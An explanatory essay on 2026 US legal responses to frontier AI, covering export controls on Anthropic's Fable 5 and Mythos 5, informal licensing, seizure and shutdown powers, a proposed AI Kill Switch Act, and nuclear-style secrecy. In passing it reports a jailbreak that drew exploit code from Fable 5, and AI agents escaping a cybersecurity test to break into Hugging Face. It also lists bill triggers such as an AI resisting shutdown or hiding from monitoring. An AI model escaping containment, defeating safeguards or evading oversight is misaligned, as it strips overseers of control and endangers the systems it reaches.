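On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

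At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Dawn reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," and according to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

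The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back online the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

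Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for that decision and offered no hearing or appeal.

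Anthropic did not challenge the controls in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. Legion argued that the directive exceeded ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the directive comes from one side of the dispute. No judge ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

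### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions in the June 12 letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. One, in ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and expressly mentions notifying a single person that a license is required. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that Lutnick's letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

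The other provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. A powerful hacking tool could well create such a risk, but it is much harder to see how the provision justifies a ban on Canadian lawyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

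Neither provision matters for ordinary users unless access to the model is an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights or code. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside its rules if no technology or source code is transferred, and it has left them on its website. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to a technology is not a "release," the legal term for revealing it to a foreigner. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access. The bill suggests that BIS lacks this power now, but it is weaker evidence than the opinions and the rule, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that already exists.

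Commerce's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If foreigners can copy much of what a model does through its answers, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. A counterargument in Harvard Law Review compares models to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, which machines run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be far easier than reconstructing a program, but it suggests that the possibility of copying is not enough to make access a transfer. Distillation also produces a new model and does not give the copier the original weights.

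The government might instead treat the model's answers as the export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, observes that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably covers instructions for a cyberattack. This theory would work for a dangerous answer that a foreigner actually receives, but it would not easily justify a ban on all answers, including recipes and essays, unless Commerce can show that Anthropic's filters don't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The theory also fits poorly with Lutnick's letter, which named the models, not their outputs.

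Anthropic had its own defense, an exception for software already widely available to the public. This defense is hard to reconcile with the argument that users never receive the model, because a company that keeps its weights secret can hardly claim to have published them.

Under the present rules, ordinary use of a model is probably not an export. The directive had a stronger legal basis for employees who work directly with the weights, which are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein notes that even there it could have backfired by shutting out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

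The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would not have solved the government's problem. It covers services, but Commerce would have had to deal with the exemption for informational materials. The most relevant emergency, declared in 2019 over foreign threats to information technology, targeted imports from foreign adversaries.

### How strong were the security reasons?

The government had a real danger to worry about. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious failure of the safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

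Anthropic disputed how serious the failure was, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's test on other models, all of them, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check at least part of its claim. The government has published no comparable evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. Anthropic reported that the center's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the failure of the old safeguards justified taking the model away from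 everyone.

An unnamed official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. This reason justifies a short delay better than one narrow jailbreak does, but it has little to do with nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the remark and concludes that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market altogether and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The remark is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it.

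Some observers suspected the controls were revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated them. But within two weeks the administration had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, so revenge is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI announced on June 26 that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

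The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two episodes amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. Some of the best evidence for this charge comes from officials' own statements. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

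The administration can reply that it has kept within the June 2 order. The disclaimer means only that the order's own section on AI models creates no licensing power, and another clause preserves the authority that agencies have under other laws. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, the White House defended the controls as balancing innovation with national security. No rule requires developers to ask permission before a release, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers stay out.

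"Licensing" therefore overstates the law but describes the incentives fairly well. A developer may release a model without asking permission, but it has seen what happened to a competitor whose model worried officials.

Many of the critics do not object to the power itself. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The disagreement is mostly about standards and procedure. The government has done poorly on both, giving Anthropic no published test to meet and little time to respond.

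The review system that followed is not much more open. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On September 9, a coalition asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the rules stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

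On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called it "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves." A voluntary accord cannot take away Commerce's powers under ECRA, so any of the six could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic got in June.

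## Could the government take over, shut down or classify AI?

No current law clearly lets a president nationalize an AI company in peacetime or make its research secret. The Communications Act of 1934 might let a president close or occupy data centers during a war or the threat of one, though it is unclear whether the law covers them. Nuclear secrecy rules are far stricter than any that apply to AI, and only Congress could extend them to cover it.

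### Taking a company's property

Title II of the original DPA let the president requisition property, which meant taking it and paying the owner. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the titles on price and wage controls, labor disputes and credit. The surviving titles let the government direct some of a company's work but leave the company in its owners' hands.

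Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still gives the president a narrower seizure power. The president can place a compulsory order for military supplies and take possession of the plant if its operator refuses. But the order must be for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic weapons program, a category that fits artillery shells far better than a commercial chatbot. A president who seized an AI company without a statute would be in the same position as Truman when he lost *Youngstown*.

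Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use, which courts usually set at market value. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could recover for the customers it lost, as well as for the use of its buildings and equipment. On that reasoning, even a temporary takeover of a leading AI developer could be very expensive.

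Shutting a business down can cost the government much less than taking it over. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to more useful work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines. So officials who only want a model switched off have a financial reason to order a shutdown instead of a takeover.

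The difficulty of a takeover would also depend on which of a developer's main assets the government wanted. Model weights are the easiest to take, because they are a file, and the hardest to value. If the government takes a copy, the company still has its own. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so the company could probably claim compensation for losing exclusivity, but a judge would struggle to value a copy that only the military used. Chips have a market price, but they often belong to a cloud company, so seizing them could mean taking them from a different firm and cutting off its other customers.

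The government cannot seize the staff. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, so researchers who objected to a takeover could resign. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the government avoided a similar problem by directing the companies' own presidents to keep running them. That might work less well at an AI company, because its models go out of date quickly and the government would need willing researchers to build new ones.

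### Closing or occupying a data center

Section 706 of the Communications Act is the closest thing to a physical shutdown power. The president could take over telephone and telegraph systems during the First World War, but that authority lapsed, according to a congressional report on the wire power. Section 706 covered radio when the Act passed in 1934, and Congress added wire communication in January 1942.

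The president can use the radio power after proclaiming "war or a threat of war" or "public peril or disaster or other national emergency," or to preserve American neutrality. The wire power requires "a state or threat of war involving the United States." Under either power, the president can close a station, have its equipment removed, or let a government department use it. The wire power ends six months after the war or threat does. The U.S. Code still contains a provision for Congress to end it sooner by concurrent resolution, but this is a form of legislative veto that *Chadha* almost certainly made unenforceable.

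Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, points out in *No Congressional Approval Needed* (JURIST, 2025) that the Act defines neither "war" nor "national emergency." At least one president appears to have used these powers, although Joyce thinks none has. The notes in the Code list an executive order on the use and control of radio stations from December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which Truman revoked in 1947.

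The wire clause mostly determines whether the Act covers a data center. The Act defines wire communication to include the "facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to sending signals by wire or cable. A data center that runs a chatbot receives questions and sends answers over cables, so the government could call it a facility for wire communication. Jessica Rosenworcel, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), used this clause to warn that a president could shut down the internet, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*.

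The company could answer that a data center mainly computes and that its cables are incidental. Nearly every modern business sends data over a wire, so the government's reading would let a president close almost any of them. A court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably require clearer authorization than a definition written with telephones in mind. The company's argument is strongest for a building where it trains a model and serves no customers. But a president might not need to win the dispute, because closing the network links outside the building would cut off the model's users, and those links are much more clearly facilities for wire communication.

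The radio clause is easier to trigger but fits data centers poorly. It covers any "device" that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, note that this definition technically covers many modern computers, though perhaps not servers that communicate only through optical fiber. They think the government is unlikely to use the clause against AI, and the history of the wording supports them. Congress added it in 1951 to deal with radio equipment that an enemy could use for navigation, a purpose unrelated to what a computer calculates.

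A third clause lets a president at war order any "carrier" to give some messages priority. Matthew Conaty, who has studied the section at the University of Pennsylvania, told GBH that "carrier" might cover internet providers. That became harder to argue in January 2025, when a federal appeals court ruled that broadband companies provide an "information service" and that the FCC cannot regulate them as carriers.

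Section 706 provides compensation for "use or control" of a facility but does not mention closure, which is the same distinction drawn in the gold mine case. Rep. Anna Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, which never became law, would have required the government to compensate providers and their customers for any shutdown.

### A shutdown power written for AI

In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous AI system shut down.

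The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the operator sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Their operators would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model, cut off users and shut the system down. The department could order any of those steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or escaping human control. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

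The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the company would have to preserve the weights, so a shutdown would be reversible. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill provides for much more procedure than Anthropic got when Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June. It also requires the department to find that an incident has already happened, so the department could not use this power against a model that only looked dangerous. A jailbreak like the one in June would probably not qualify unless serious harm followed.

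The bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties, while the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The testing exclusion may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of this environment. The third-party requirement is a harder problem, but the agent also used a GPT model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so part of the system might have been covered.

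Bill Gates has objected to the whole idea, saying that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off. He prefers mandatory monitoring, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). But the emergency order is aimed at cases where a company can shut down its model and does not want to.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends. If it isn't, he can reintroduce it as a member of the new Democratic majority's leadership. In September the Senate blocked a separate bill from Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to include a way for humans to shut down their systems.

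### Why nuclear information is born secret

Secrecy could stop a technology from spreading without shutting down any facilities. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a very strong example in American law. Besides controlling nuclear knowledge, it made the government the only lawful owner of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. In 1954 Congress let private companies operate licensed reactors, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel.

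The secrecy rules remained in force after the monopoly ended. The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, so lawyers call it "born secret." Ordinary classification requires an official to decide that a government document is secret. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, with no clearance or government contract, would have created Restricted Data. Someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States can go to prison for life.

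The government tested the doctrine in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. The government sued, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data even if every piece had come from unclassified sources.

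Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction that March. American courts almost never block publication in advance, and eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because a statute expressly authorized injunctions and because the article dealt with a current weapon. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage a free press, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

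The magazine appealed, but in September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article appeared in the November issue. No higher court ever decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to suppress an idea that a private citizen worked out independently, so Warren's ruling is a weak precedent. It does show that a judge may accept the doctrine when the feared harm is large enough.

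### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers more than nuclear technology. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies, and if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can seek compensation. The Patent Office counted about 6,000 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2022.

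In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one of these orders for a device that encrypted data. He could have gone to prison for discussing his own work. After he and the university protested publicly, the government withdrew the order within about two months. The National Security Agency (NSA) then looked for a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers submit papers to the agency before publishing them, though Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented.

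The government could probably use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 against an AI technique that someone tried to patent. But the law applies only to inventions, and mostly through patent applications, which a developer can avoid filing by relying on trade secrecy.

### Could AI research be classified?

The best-known claim that officials considered classifying AI comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he described meetings that year with members of the Biden administration. By his account, they told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

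Andreessen's account needs some caution because he was recalling private conversations, which he gave as a reason for supporting Trump. It also conflicts with the administration's published policy. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting models with freely available weights, finding too little evidence to justify it. A congressional commission on China proposed something closer to a government project than a ban on publication, recommending in November 2024 that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI.

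If an official did make the remark, the official promised more than a president could do alone. The Atomic Energy Act's three subjects do not include AI, and Bullock and colleagues think the government is somewhat unlikely to use the act to license AI without new legislation. The general classification system, under President Barack Obama's 2009 executive order, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The government could use that order to classify work that a developer did under a defense contract, but not a paper that the company's researchers wrote on their own.

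Congress could write a born-secret law for AI, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. The nuclear category, Restricted Data, covers a fairly narrow body of knowledge, although its definition is broad. The mathematics of AI is mostly linear algebra, calculus and probability, which universities teach to undergraduates. In 1945 most of the people who understood how to build an atomic bomb worked for the government or its allies. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and companies and universities around the world have built on it since.

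Secrecy would also do more harm with AI than with the hydrogen bomb, which has no ordinary customers. Businesses and households use AI every day, often without knowing how it works. Foreign competition limits the benefit of secrecy. Despite wartime secrecy, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 with help from spies. Chinese companies already train capable models and publish the weights, and an American secrecy law could not take back what they know.

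The analogy fits particular company secrets better, such as the weights of an unreleased model or an unpublished training method. Few people hold these, and developers already guard them. Export controls also limit how far a company can share some of this material with foreigners. The First Amendment may protect weights less than research papers because, as Bullock and colleagues explain, weights are instructions to a computer that humans cannot read. Source code has a stronger claim to protection. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated it as protected expression and ruled against export limits on encryption software, but later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

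The existing Act already covers nuclear secrets that come out of an AI model. If a model produced a workable weapon design, the text would be Restricted Data even though no human wrote it. This makes testing difficult, because a company cannot freely collect correct answers to compare with its model's output. Anthropic dealt with the problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, on a classifier that flags dangerous nuclear conversations. It is less clear whether the weights of a model that could produce such a design would be Restricted Data.

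### Keeping a secret voluntarily

A recent discovery comes closer to Andreessen's story about secret mathematics than anything the government has ordered. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, but they did not mention a legal order in their statement.

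Voluntary withholding has so far done much of what a secrecy order would do, and the companies could still warn the public to switch to newer encryption standards without the same weaknesses. A supporter of secrecy laws could respond that the public was lucky, because a less careful company might have published everything.

The discovery also shows that such a secret may not last long. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months, and they warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Organizations that move more slowly will be relying on nobody else making the same discovery and using it before they switch.
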